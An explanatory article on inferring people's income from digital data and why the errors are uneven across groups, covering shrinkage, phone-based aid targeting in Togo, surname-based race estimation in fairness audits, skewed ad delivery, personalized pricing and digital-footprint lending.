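A lender that estimates income equally well for everyone can still reject more applicants from a lower-income group. In practice, estimates are also often less accurate for some groups than for others. They tend to overestimate poor people's incomes and underestimate rich people's, even when nothing in the data reflects prejudice.

### Where unequal errors come from

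The simplest reason errors differ between groups is that there is less data on some groups than on others. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped Togo's government estimate poverty from mobile phone records, as they report in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). In a national survey from 2018 and 2019, 79% of men owned a phone, compared with 53% of women. In rural areas, the figures were 71% and 33%. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number lived on an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none. Data brokers also have less data on poorer people, and what they have is less accurate.

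A model can also be wrong about people it has plenty of data on, because the same behavior can mean different things in different groups. Suppose a model is trained on 900 city residents and 100 farmers, and each extra dollar of monthly phone spending goes with $20 more income among the city residents but $5 among the farmers. If phone spending is similarly distributed in both groups and the model has a single weight for it, that weight will be about $18.50, which is nearly right for the city residents but almost four times the correct value for the farmers.

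Collecting more data of the same kind would not help the farmers. With 9,900 city residents and 100 farmers, the weight would rise to $19.85. A separate weight for farmers would solve the problem, but the researchers would need to know who farms and have data on enough farmers to estimate it.

Training data can also be out of date. In Togo, precision fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. Aiken and colleagues note that this loss was nearly as large as the method's advantage over choosing poor areas.

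The labels may be wrong in different ways for different groups. Suppose a job pays men $60,000 and women $50,000, and employs equal numbers of each. A study that labels everyone with the job's average pay gives them all $55,000. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will overestimate every woman's income by $5,000 and underestimate every man's by the same amount, but testing it against the labels will show no error.

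### Why poor people look richer than they are

A model with little information about a person keeps its errors small by predicting an income close to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and its size depends on the correlation r between predicted and true incomes.

Let y be a person's true income and p the predicted income, both measured in standard deviations from the average. (If incomes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Assume the predictions are calibrated, meaning that people with prediction p have an average income of p.

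1. The covariance of p and y measures how much they vary together. Calibration makes it equal to the variance of p:

   Cov(p, y) = E[p × E(y | p)] = E[p²] = Var(p)

2. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of y is 1, so

   r = Var(p) / SD(p) = SD(p)

   With an r of 0.43, for example, the predictions are only 43% as spread out as the incomes.

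3. If p and y are jointly normal, the average prediction rises in a straight line with true income, with a slope of Cov(p, y) / Var(y) = r². For people z standard deviations from the average,

   average prediction = r² × z

The best Facebook model had an r of 0.43, so its r² is about 0.185. If someone's income were two standard deviations above or below the average, the model would typically place them only about 0.37 standard deviations from the average in the same direction. About 17% of people two standard deviations below the average would get a prediction above it, and only about one in 75,000 would get a prediction as low as their true income.

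This is compatible with calibration. People with a predicted income of −0.37 do have an average income of −0.37, but they include a few very poor people and many who are close to average. The prediction is therefore too high for the poorest among them.

The effect on a decision depends on how the decision-maker uses the predictions. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation below the average income, but this model would place only 1% there. A program with a fixed income limit at that point would therefore select almost nobody. A program that helps the 16% with the lowest predicted incomes would fill all its places, though many would go to the wrong people.

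Data on places fit the rule well. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) predicted household wealth from satellite images at about 69,000 survey sites in 30 African countries. Their models had an r² between 0.74 and 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79. They overestimated wealth in poorer places and underestimated it in richer ones.

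One of their corrections divides the predictions by the slope to stretch them back out. This helps when comparing the averages of large groups, but it also magnifies the errors. With an r of 0.43, the typical error for an individual would rise from 0.90 to 2.10 standard deviations, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone.

Shrinkage interacts with the other causes of error. If thin records reduce r to 0.2 for some group, a model that accounts for the lower r will place members who are two standard deviations below average only 0.08 standard deviations below it, so the poorest people with the thinnest records will look almost exactly average.

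A model that can also detect group membership shrinks its estimates towards the average of each person's own group. For example, if two groups have average incomes half a standard deviation below and above the overall average, and r is 0.43 within each, the model will give different estimates for two people who both earn one standard deviation more than the overall average. It will place the person from the poorer group at about −0.22 standard deviations from the overall average and the person from the richer group at about 0.59.

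### Measuring errors by group

Auditors of a model that flags people as having low incomes can compare its false-positive rate (the share of others it wrongly flags) between groups. Two other measures are also common:

- The false-negative rate is the share of people with low incomes whom the model misses.
- Calibration by group means that a prediction is equally reliable in every group. If the model gives people a 40% chance of a low income, 40% of them should have one in each group. For a plain flag, the counterpart is that the same share of flags is right in each group.

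Which error matters more depends on the decision. In a cash-aid program, a false negative leaves a poor family without aid. If a lender refuses everyone the model flags as poor, a false positive keeps a better-off person from getting a loan.

These measures usually cannot all be equal when one group is poorer. The imperfect classifier from the earlier lending example shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
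|---|---|---|
| Share with low incomes | 15% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 78% |

The last row follows from the others:

odds that a flag is right = odds of a low income × (1 − false-negative rate) / false-positive rate

If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the last part of the formula is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 in both. The odds of a low income are 0.18 in group A and 1 in group B, so the odds that a flag is right must differ too. To make group A's flags as reliable as group B's without missing more poor people, the lender would have to cut group A's false-positive rate to 3.5%, and the two groups would then have different error rates. All three measures can match only in special cases, such as when the model never flags anyone wrongly.

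An auditor who reports only one measure can therefore make the same model look fair or unfair.

### Cash aid in Togo

Togo's government launched an emergency cash program called Novissi in April 2020. The government had no register of poor households, and the latest census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. Later in 2020, it wanted to reach poor people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, but could afford to pay only 29% of those who registered.

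Aiken and colleagues surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers and matched their answers to records of their calls, texts, mobile payments and data use. They trained a model to estimate poverty from these records, and the program paid the people the model estimated to be poorest. They then simulated how many of the poorest 29% each possible method would have missed, which they call the exclusion error. They also simulated a nationwide program using the earlier household survey.

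| Method of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, rural program | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first | 78% | 76% |
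| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural program, but it still missed 53% of the people in the poorest 29%. The program had as many places as there were people in that group, so 53% of the places went to people outside it. Many of those recipients were still poor, since about three quarters of people in the rural survey fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

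A proxy means test estimates a household's consumption from facts such as its size and possessions. It did much better than the phone model in the nationwide simulation, but the government would have needed up-to-date answers from every household to use it. Putting farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model nationwide.

The rural figures use a 12-question proxy means test as the ground truth because the phone survey did not measure consumption. The test explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version designed for rural areas explained 17% there. The 53% therefore measures disagreement with another estimate of consumption, though the nationwide simulation used actual consumption and gave a similar figure.

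The researchers found that the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and that accuracy differed only slightly by ethnicity, religion, age and type of household. No method selected every group in proportion to its share of the poor, and selecting by area produced the largest mismatches.

These checks covered only the 4,171 households, out of 6,171, that gave a phone number with recent activity, so they cannot show how the program affected the two thirds of rural women who had no phone. Registration was another obstacle, as about 40% of eligible people tried to register and 72% of those succeeded. Roughly seven in ten eligible people therefore did not register, and the model's estimate could not affect them.

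Location accounted for much of the model's accuracy. Nationwide, its estimates correlated with consumption at 0.46, compared with 0.42 for a version that used only the regions where people made calls. The model would probably have been bad at identifying poor people in richer regions.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* that proxy means tests were more accurate than phone records, but that phone records were more cost-effective when the budget was small compared with the number of households to screen. They estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' aid programs. Their data, described in an earlier version of the paper, included detailed surveys of 5,000 households in Bangladesh.

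*Poverty Mapping* summarizes a study of Afghanistan that reached an AUC of 0.78 by combining phone records with survey answers. The study also warned that such a system misses households without phones. J-PAL, a poverty research center, summarizes a follow-up in four countries in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*. Phone records predicted stable measures such as possessions better than changeable ones such as food security. Phone records may therefore be less useful for finding people who have only just become poor.

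### When race has to be guessed

Few studies of inferred income appear to report errors by race, sex or age. The correlation of 0.43 for Facebook profiles and the AUC of 0.75 for browsing histories are overall scores, so they cannot show whether either model works equally well for Black women and white men.

Small samples are one reason error rates are hard to measure for subgroups. The Facebook study had 2,623 participants. If 12% of them were Black and a tenth of those had very low incomes, the false-negative rate for poor Black participants would be calculated from about 31 people. A measured rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

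Another obstacle is that many datasets do not record race. American lenders must not discriminate by race, but for loans other than mortgages they generally may not require applicants to state it. Auditors therefore often guess race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

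Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r, and P(g | r) is the share of all members of that group who live in area g. The sum in the denominator runs over every group r′, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A woman with this surname lives in an area that is home to 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 white Americans. BISG calculates her probability of being Black as 0.5 × 8 / (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 80%. If she moves to an area where the two figures are reversed, the estimate falls to 20%, although her name and race have not changed.

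The formula also assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is often untrue. Korean and Vietnamese Americans, for example, tend to have different surnames and live in different places, but BISG puts both in a single Asian category.

### Errors that rise with neighborhood income

Mostly white areas tend to be richer, so BISG is likely to misclassify Black people more often in rich areas. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) measured this among North Carolina voters who had stated their race. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the lowest-income areas and more than 65% in the highest-income areas. On average, its error rate for Black voters rose by 3.7 percentage points for each additional $10,000 of neighborhood income.

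Dasanaike also asked language models to guess each voter's race from their full name and county. The table shows the share of each group in North Carolina that the models and BISG each classified correctly.

| Voters | BISG | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.0% | 84.4% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| Black | 53.1% | 80.0% | 68.3% | 52.1% |
| Hispanic | 77.0% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
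| Asian | 60.5% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 70.2% |

Gemini was far better than BISG at identifying Black voters, probably because it could use first and middle names. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini had the same names but was no better than BISG. BISG was also at a disadvantage because it had only each voter's county, although it can use much smaller areas.

Gemini's errors for Black voters were not statistically significantly related to neighborhood income, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06), so a smaller version of the problem may remain. For Hispanic voters, both methods' errors rose with neighborhood income.

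Language models don't need a table of surnames by race, so researchers can use them in countries that don't publish one. Their errors still depend on how distinctive a group's names are. On Lebanese voter records, Gemini correctly identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12% of Roman Catholics.

*Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) keeps the BISG formula but improves the information about names. The Census Bureau publishes racial shares only for surnames that at least 100 people have. For the roughly 10% of the population with rarer surnames, standard BISG relies on location alone. In North Carolina and Florida, this group includes 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6–11% of white voters.

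Their method converts each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar spellings or origins have similar numbers. A model trained on the listed names can then estimate racial shares for unlisted names. The best version used first, middle and last names and greatly reduced the relationship between errors and neighborhood income among voters with unlisted surnames.

Dasanaike and Imai conclude that missing surnames cause much of the relationship, but their figures make this doubtful for Black voters as a whole. Only about 8% of the Black voters in their data had unlisted surnames, too few to explain a rise in the error rate from 40% to more than 65% unless such names are much more common in rich areas. Better use of first names and location probably matters more for Black voters with listed surnames.

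### How a wrong guess changes the measured gap

Errors in guessing race can bias an audit as well as add noise. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of using estimated probabilities of race. Thresholding assigns each person to a single group if the probability is high enough. Weighting splits each person between the groups, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A and a 30% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B.

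Suppose a rich neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighborhood has the reverse. An auditor knows only where the applicants live. The table shows the gap in approval rates between the two groups under three lending policies. The first and third policies come from the paper, and the second is an added example.

| Approval rates | True gap | Gap with thresholding | Gap with weighting |
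|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100%, poor area 0%, for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: A 100%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 0% | 52 points | 88 points | 35 points |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Thresholding treats everyone in the rich area as a member of A and everyone in the poor area as a member of B, so it measures the gap between neighborhoods. Weighting gives the exact gap between groups if lenders treat neighbors from both groups alike. If lenders favor A over B within each neighborhood, as in the second row, weighting underestimates the gap because it assumes neighbors have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to.

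Chen and colleagues then took about 17 million American mortgage applications for which race was known, and guessed race from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 generally increased the overstatement, and it raised the share of applicants not assigned a race from 6.5% to 63%. The test did not use surnames, but the researchers think the same mechanism largely explains why earlier BISG audits overstated gaps.

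Using guessed race can understate a gap between groups rather than overstate it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines audits that put guessed race into a regression. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 for insurance and white drivers pay $1,000. If 70% of the people an auditor labels Black are Black, and 10% of the people labeled white are Black, the averages for the two labels will be $1,140 and $1,020. The measured gap is then $120 instead of $200.

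This calculation assumes that mistakes about race are unrelated to the price within each group. In North Carolina, Xin and colleagues found that BISG's mistakes varied with the income and racial makeup of ZIP codes and remained related to car insurance prices after they adjusted for other factors. The measured gaps could therefore be too small or too large.

Guessed race can still help make a model fairer. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six methods of reducing bias using guesses of race or sex. When the guesses were reasonably accurate, the models were fairer than the best ordinary model and about as accurate.

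Using BISG to audit a model that estimates income is especially risky because shrinkage and BISG's errors can reinforce each other. Shrinkage makes the model underestimate the incomes of well-off Black people, who are more likely to live in areas where BISG mistakes Black residents for white ones. The Black people whom BISG labels correctly tend to be poorer, and shrinkage makes the model overestimate their incomes. The audit could therefore find that the model overestimates Black people's incomes, while missing those whose incomes the model underestimates most.

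## Uses in advertising, pricing and lending

Advertisers, shops and lenders mostly want to predict what people will do, such as click on an ad, accept a high price or repay a loan. Status helps to predict all of these, so a system can sort people partly by status without estimating their income. Audits show that advertising systems sort people by race and sex even when advertisers don't ask them to. A German retailer used details such as the customer's device and email provider to decide who could pay later. Tests of online prices have found large differences between shoppers but haven't shown that shops charge people according to their inferred income.

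### How an ad finds a lopsided audience

An advertiser can aim at rich or poor people directly by buying an audience from a data broker, although those audiences contain many errors. But even an advertiser that tries to reach everyone may end up with a lopsided audience, because the platform decides who actually sees each ad. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe how this works on Facebook:

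1. The advertiser supplies the text, a picture, a target audience and a budget.
2. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user.
3. The platform considers both the bids and how relevant it expects each ad to be to the user, so a relevant ad can beat a higher bid.

Suppose, in a simplified auction, that the platform values each ad by multiplying its bid for a click by the predicted probability of a click. A trucking company bids $1 on a job ad, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Showing the ad is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the trucking ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so no women see the job even though the platform predicted they would click half as often as men.

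Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether this happens in practice. They aimed several job ads at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people reached were 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads.

Users' reactions could not explain all the skew. The researchers made some pictures more than 98% transparent, so they looked blank to people but software could still read them. Facebook delivered the ads differently depending on whether the hidden picture was stereotypically male or female, which suggests it classified the pictures automatically.

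An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The same ad's audience was more than 55% male with a very low budget and less than 45% male with a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. If advertisers also bid more for rich users, low-budget ads would reach mostly poorer people, but the experiment measured only sex and race.

### Later audits of job and college ads

A follow-up to the early job results found that differences in men's and women's qualifications could not explain the skew. The study, summarized in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025), paired jobs that required the same qualifications but whose employers had different shares of men and women.

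In an earlier study, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), the same three researchers ran paired ads for public and for-profit colleges on Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build audiences of 15,000 Black people from one set of regions and 15,000 white people from another, so they could infer a viewer's race from their region. They then repeated each test with the regions swapped.

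They ran the two ads in each pair at the same time, with the same audience and budget, and calculated

skew = Black share of the for-profit ad's viewers − Black share of the public ad's viewers

Anything that affects both ads equally, such as more white users being online that day, drops out of this comparison.

With neutral pictures, the for-profit college's ad had a larger share of Black viewers in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, in which the for-profit colleges showed Black students more often. For one pair of colleges, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points. In a separate test of colleges whose marketing or recruitment had attracted legal scrutiny, 52% of the viewers of an ad for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University.

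Meta's predictions may have been accurate, since 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. But accurate predictions can still do harm. Research that Imana and colleagues cite found that students at for-profit colleges default on more loans and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. A platform that learns from past recruitment can steer more Black students towards these colleges, even if the colleges aim their ads at everyone.

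This is only indirect evidence that for-profit colleges' ads reach poorer people. Black Americans have lower incomes on average, but the voter records did not include income, and Meta could have been showing the ads to better-off Black users.

The evidence on gambling ads is even more limited. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) tracked the ads that 132 users saw and found that problematic ads made up a larger share for some users than for others. This finding covers a broad category of ads and doesn't establish that gambling ads reach poorer people more often.

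### Reducing the skew

Under a 2022 legal settlement, Meta built a system to reduce skew in housing ads, and later extended it to job and credit ads. The system compares each sex or racial group's share of an ad's views with that group's share of views for all ads over the previous 30 days, then adjusts the bids. It does not cover college ads.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an employer with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. The settlement allows this because it measures differences between groups, not how many people see an ad. The researchers' own method reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

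Meta's system also relies on BISG to estimate race, so BISG's errors may affect the system's corrections. Imana and colleagues (2025) show that these errors can also hide skew from auditors.

Google has no gender label for some of its users, which creates a different problem for poorer people. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses. The ads disproportionately reached users whom Google had labeled male. This imbalance could partly reflect who searches for business advice.

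The agency could have run separate campaigns for men and women, but this would have excluded everyone without a label. These people tend to have small digital footprints, which are associated with low socioeconomic status. Corpus and Koenecke therefore included unlabeled users in the plan and divided the budget accordingly. This reduced the skew and raised costs less than more detailed targeting would have.

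Public agencies have particular reason to worry about who misses their ads, because they may fail to reach the people a program is for, while a commercial advertiser loses some customers. Corpus and Koenecke cite a California campaign for a food benefit that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers.

### Prices for everyone and prices for one person

A shop uses dynamic pricing if it charges everyone more for umbrellas when it rains. It uses surveillance pricing, also called personalized pricing, if it charges one customer more because her purchase history suggests she never compares prices. In testimony to the US Senate, Hedges (2026) argues that dynamic pricing can help markets work efficiently and that only surveillance pricing deserves scrutiny.

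Location makes the distinction between general and personalized pricing less clear. A shop may set one price for everyone who buys at a branch, or it may use a customer's home address as part of a personal profile. Both can make people in poor areas pay more, but only the second requires information about the individual.

Shops can also use discounts to hide personalized prices. If a shop raises a price from $16 to $20 for everyone and sends half its customers a 20% coupon, those customers still pay $16 and the others pay $4 more.

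### What pricing tools can do

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began a study of companies that sell pricing tools. FTC staff (2025) published early findings from documents supplied by six companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. They describe three main types of tool:

- Price-targeting tools recommend prices for a group of stores, a location or a particular buyer.
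- Profiling tools sort customers into groups that then receive different ads or discounts.
- Ranking tools change which products a shopper sees first.

The tools can use location, past purchases, demographic data and mouse movements. In one of the report's examples, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results, partly because of the person's ZIP code. Each thermometer's price stays the same, but a parent in a hurry may not scroll down to the cheaper ones.

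These examples are hypothetical, as the law firm BCLP points out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and some of the companies objected that their tools were not meant for setting individual prices. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, went further in an FTC press release, saying that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". The staff's report is good evidence that companies sell tools capable of this, but much weaker evidence of how often shops use them to change the price of the same product, or of whether income plays a part.

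### The Instacart test

Researchers can test whether shoppers pay different prices by having many people look up the same product at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports such a test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Groundwork recruited 437 shoppers with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union in September 2025, and analyzed complete data from 193 of them. The shoppers filled identical baskets from five stores.

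About 74% of the products had more than one price. At one store in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for a basket varied by about 7% on average.

The researchers then checked whether income, race, age, sex or previous use of Instacart explained who saw the higher prices, and found that none of them did. Instacart said it had assigned prices at random, without using income or shopping history, and ended the price tests in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

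The test would probably have detected a large surcharge for richer or poorer shoppers, but it could easily have missed a difference of half a percent. If basket totals had a standard deviation of 3%, a comparison of the richer and poorer halves of the 193 shoppers would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The volunteers were also not representative of Americans.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that Instacart's price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. This is the difference in annual spending between a family that always sees the highest prices and one that always sees the lowest. If Instacart drew new prices at random for every order, most of the difference would average out over a year.

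Instacart may be able to use household income in its pricing experiments. Groundwork Collaborative lists it among the factors the company can use, but the test found no sign that Instacart did so in the stores studied.

### Other cases of different prices

In *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026) tried to collect every publicly reported example of surveillance pricing. They work for two advocacy groups that want stricter rules. Several of their cases involve socioeconomic status in some way, but the evidence often supports a narrower conclusion than the term "surveillance pricing" suggests.

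| Company | What people found | Link to income |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking sites | Higher prices for people searching from the San Francisco area, by $500 in one case | Location, which is only a rough guide to income |
| Orbitz | More expensive hotels shown to users of Apple devices | Device, but the sites steered users to different hotels |
| Staples | Higher prices in low-income neighborhoods | Apparently a lack of nearby competitors |
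| Uber and Lyft | Different fares for the same trip requested within seconds | None shown; the companies cite market conditions |
| The Washington Post | A disclosure that it used personal data to set subscription prices | None shown |

The newspaper's disclosure is the clearest proof of personalized pricing, because New York law required it. Of these cases, Orbitz came closest to acting on inferred status, but Mac users could still book a cheap hotel at the same price as anyone else. None of the cases shows a company charging people different prices for the same product based on estimates of their incomes.

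### Why poorer people may pay less or more

Sellers care about income mainly because it helps them estimate a customer's willingness to pay, which is the highest price that person would accept for a product at that moment. Willingness to pay also depends on need and on the alternatives available. A rich person may refuse to pay $5 for a bottle of water because there is a tap nearby, while a poor person with a sick child may pay almost anything for medicine.

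A standard textbook formula gives the most profitable price for a group of customers:

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

Here e is the percentage of sales the shop loses when it raises the price by 1%. It must be greater than 1 and is assumed to stay the same at every price.

Suppose a printer cartridge costs a shop $10. Customers with cars can easily go elsewhere, so their price elasticity of demand is 3 and the most profitable price for them is $15. Customers without cars have fewer choices, so their elasticity is 2 and the most profitable price is $20. If the customers without cars are mostly poor, poorer people pay more. For a streaming subscription, poorer people could pay less, because they may be quicker to cancel.

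Personalized prices can also let people buy things they could not otherwise afford. Suppose a company sells a program that costs $10 per copy to supply. Fifty people would pay up to $40 for it, and 50 poorer people would pay up to $15. With a single price, the company earns most by charging $40, so the poorer group goes without. If it can tell the groups apart, it can charge the poorer group $15 and still charge the other group $40.

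But if the poorer group would pay up to $30, the company's best single price is $30 and everyone buys the program. Personalized pricing would then raise the richer group's price to $40 and benefit only the company.

Even a company that wanted to help poorer people could give the poorest too small a discount if it relied on estimated incomes. Models tend to overestimate the incomes of the poorest people, as the earlier arithmetic on shrinkage shows.

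### Credit from a device and an email address

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of digital footprints in lending, examined 270,399 purchases from an online furniture shop in Germany between October 2015 and December 2016. Customers received their furniture first and had 14 days to pay, so each purchase was a small loan, averaging about €318. A customer who had not paid after three reminders counted as having defaulted.

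The shop recorded ten simple details, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase. These are the default rates among customers who also had a credit score:

| Customers | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone with a credit score | 0.94% |
| Desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Android | 1.79% |
| T-Online email, from a relatively expensive internet provider | 0.51% |
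| Yahoo email | 1.96% |
| Purchase at night | 1.97% |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% |

A model that used only the digital footprint had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.683 for the credit score. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.736 because they contain largely different information, with a correlation of only about 0.1.

If risk scores follow bell curves, a lender that uses the credit score alone and turns away the riskiest-looking 10% of customers who would have paid would also turn away about 27% of those who would have defaulted. With both sources and the same 10% of good customers turned away, that share would rise to about 35%. But defaults are so rare that even the better model would reject about 30 good customers for every defaulter it rejected.

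The shop was less strict than this. It let customers pay later unless their predicted default rate was above 10%, and those it refused could still buy furniture by paying in advance. It used the digital footprint in these decisions, so this is a case of a company acting on the inference, not only of researchers showing that it was possible. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues report that the footprint affected people's access to credit and reduced defaults.

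It is less clear to what extent the shop was inferring income. Berg and colleagues had no data on customers' incomes, and they treat an iPhone as a sign of income because Bertrand and Kamenica found that link in American data. Buying at night or making typing errors may reflect impulsiveness or carelessness more than income. Fraud also accounted for 10–15% of defaults, and fraudsters' email addresses more often contained numbers.

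### Access for people without a credit score

About 6% of the purchases were by customers whose credit history was too short to produce a score. They defaulted more often (2.5%), but the footprint predicted their defaults about as well as other customers'. On purchases not used to train the model, the AUC was 0.683 for customers without a score and 0.688 for those with one.

A lender that rejects everyone without a credit score would have turned away the 97.5% of these customers who paid. A digital footprint could help such people get their first loan. It could also help someone with a poor credit score, since the two often give different results.

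Berg and colleagues suggest that lenders might use the method to extend credit to some of the two billion adults without formal financial services, but caution that results from Germany may not apply elsewhere. The customers they studied could afford furniture costing more than €100, and all had passed a basic check for fraud and bankruptcy. The data also left out people the shop had already refused, so it is hard to know how the model would perform for riskier borrowers.

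The same method can penalize reliable customers for owning cheap devices, because it scores them partly on how often other people with similar devices default. Android users with Yahoo addresses had a default rate of 4.3%, the highest among the combinations of operating system and email provider that the researchers compared. A lender that refused all of them would reject 22 reliable customers for every defaulter.

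Some customers could improve their digital footprint by changing their behavior. Anyone can type their name with capital letters once they learn that it matters, but buying an iPhone or paying for a better email service costs money. If lenders come to rely on the details that are hardest to fake, they may give more weight to those that poor people cannot afford to change.

### Upstart and the value of a degree

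Upstart, an American lending platform, uses borrowers' education to decide whether to lend to them and at what interest rate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged more to people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students than to otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Later that year, it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let a law firm monitor its model.

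Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the law firm's four reports, describes a change Upstart made to its use of education before the testing began. Upstart had grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It switched to grouping them by their graduates' average income, with a correction for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group.

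The correction compares each college with others in its group. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average in one group of colleges and $50,000 in the other. A college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000.

This removes the average difference between the two kinds of college, but a future teacher and a future engineer from the same college still receive the same value for graduate income. The correction also does not help Black students at colleges with a more mixed student body.

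### What the monitor found

The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. If this ratio was below 0.90, the monitor searched for a fairer model. The table shows the results from Relman Colfax's third report (September 2022).

| Applicants | Early 2021 | Early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Disadvantaged, ratio below 0.90 | Disadvantaged, ratio below 0.90 |
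| Female | Disadvantaged, but not below 0.90 | Disadvantaged, but not below 0.90 |
| Hispanic | Favorable ratio | Disadvantaged, but not below 0.90 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Favorable ratio | No disadvantage reported |
| Aged 62 or older | Favorable ratio | No disadvantage reported |

Interest rates also differed for Black, Hispanic and female applicants in some cases, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold. The monitor had to estimate applicants' race, so its results may contain some of the same errors as other audits that estimate race.

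These figures compare all applicants without adjusting for credit history or income, and they describe the whole model, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from education. They also cannot confirm or refute the original complaint, because Upstart had already changed how it grouped colleges. In a response reported by National Mortgage News, Upstart called the gap for Black applicants an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores.

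The monitor also checked whether any variable predicted repayment solely or largely because it was associated with a protected characteristic. It found no strong evidence of this for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was at least 62, but that did not appear to be the main reason they helped predict repayment.

The test examined variables one at a time, so it could have missed a combination of variables that acts as a proxy. A joint statement released by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) acknowledged this limitation.

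### How much accuracy to give up

The monitor found an alternative model that would have reduced the gap for Black applicants, but Upstart had updated its own model by the time the monitor finished its analysis. The two sides then disagreed about when Upstart should adopt a fairer model in the future.

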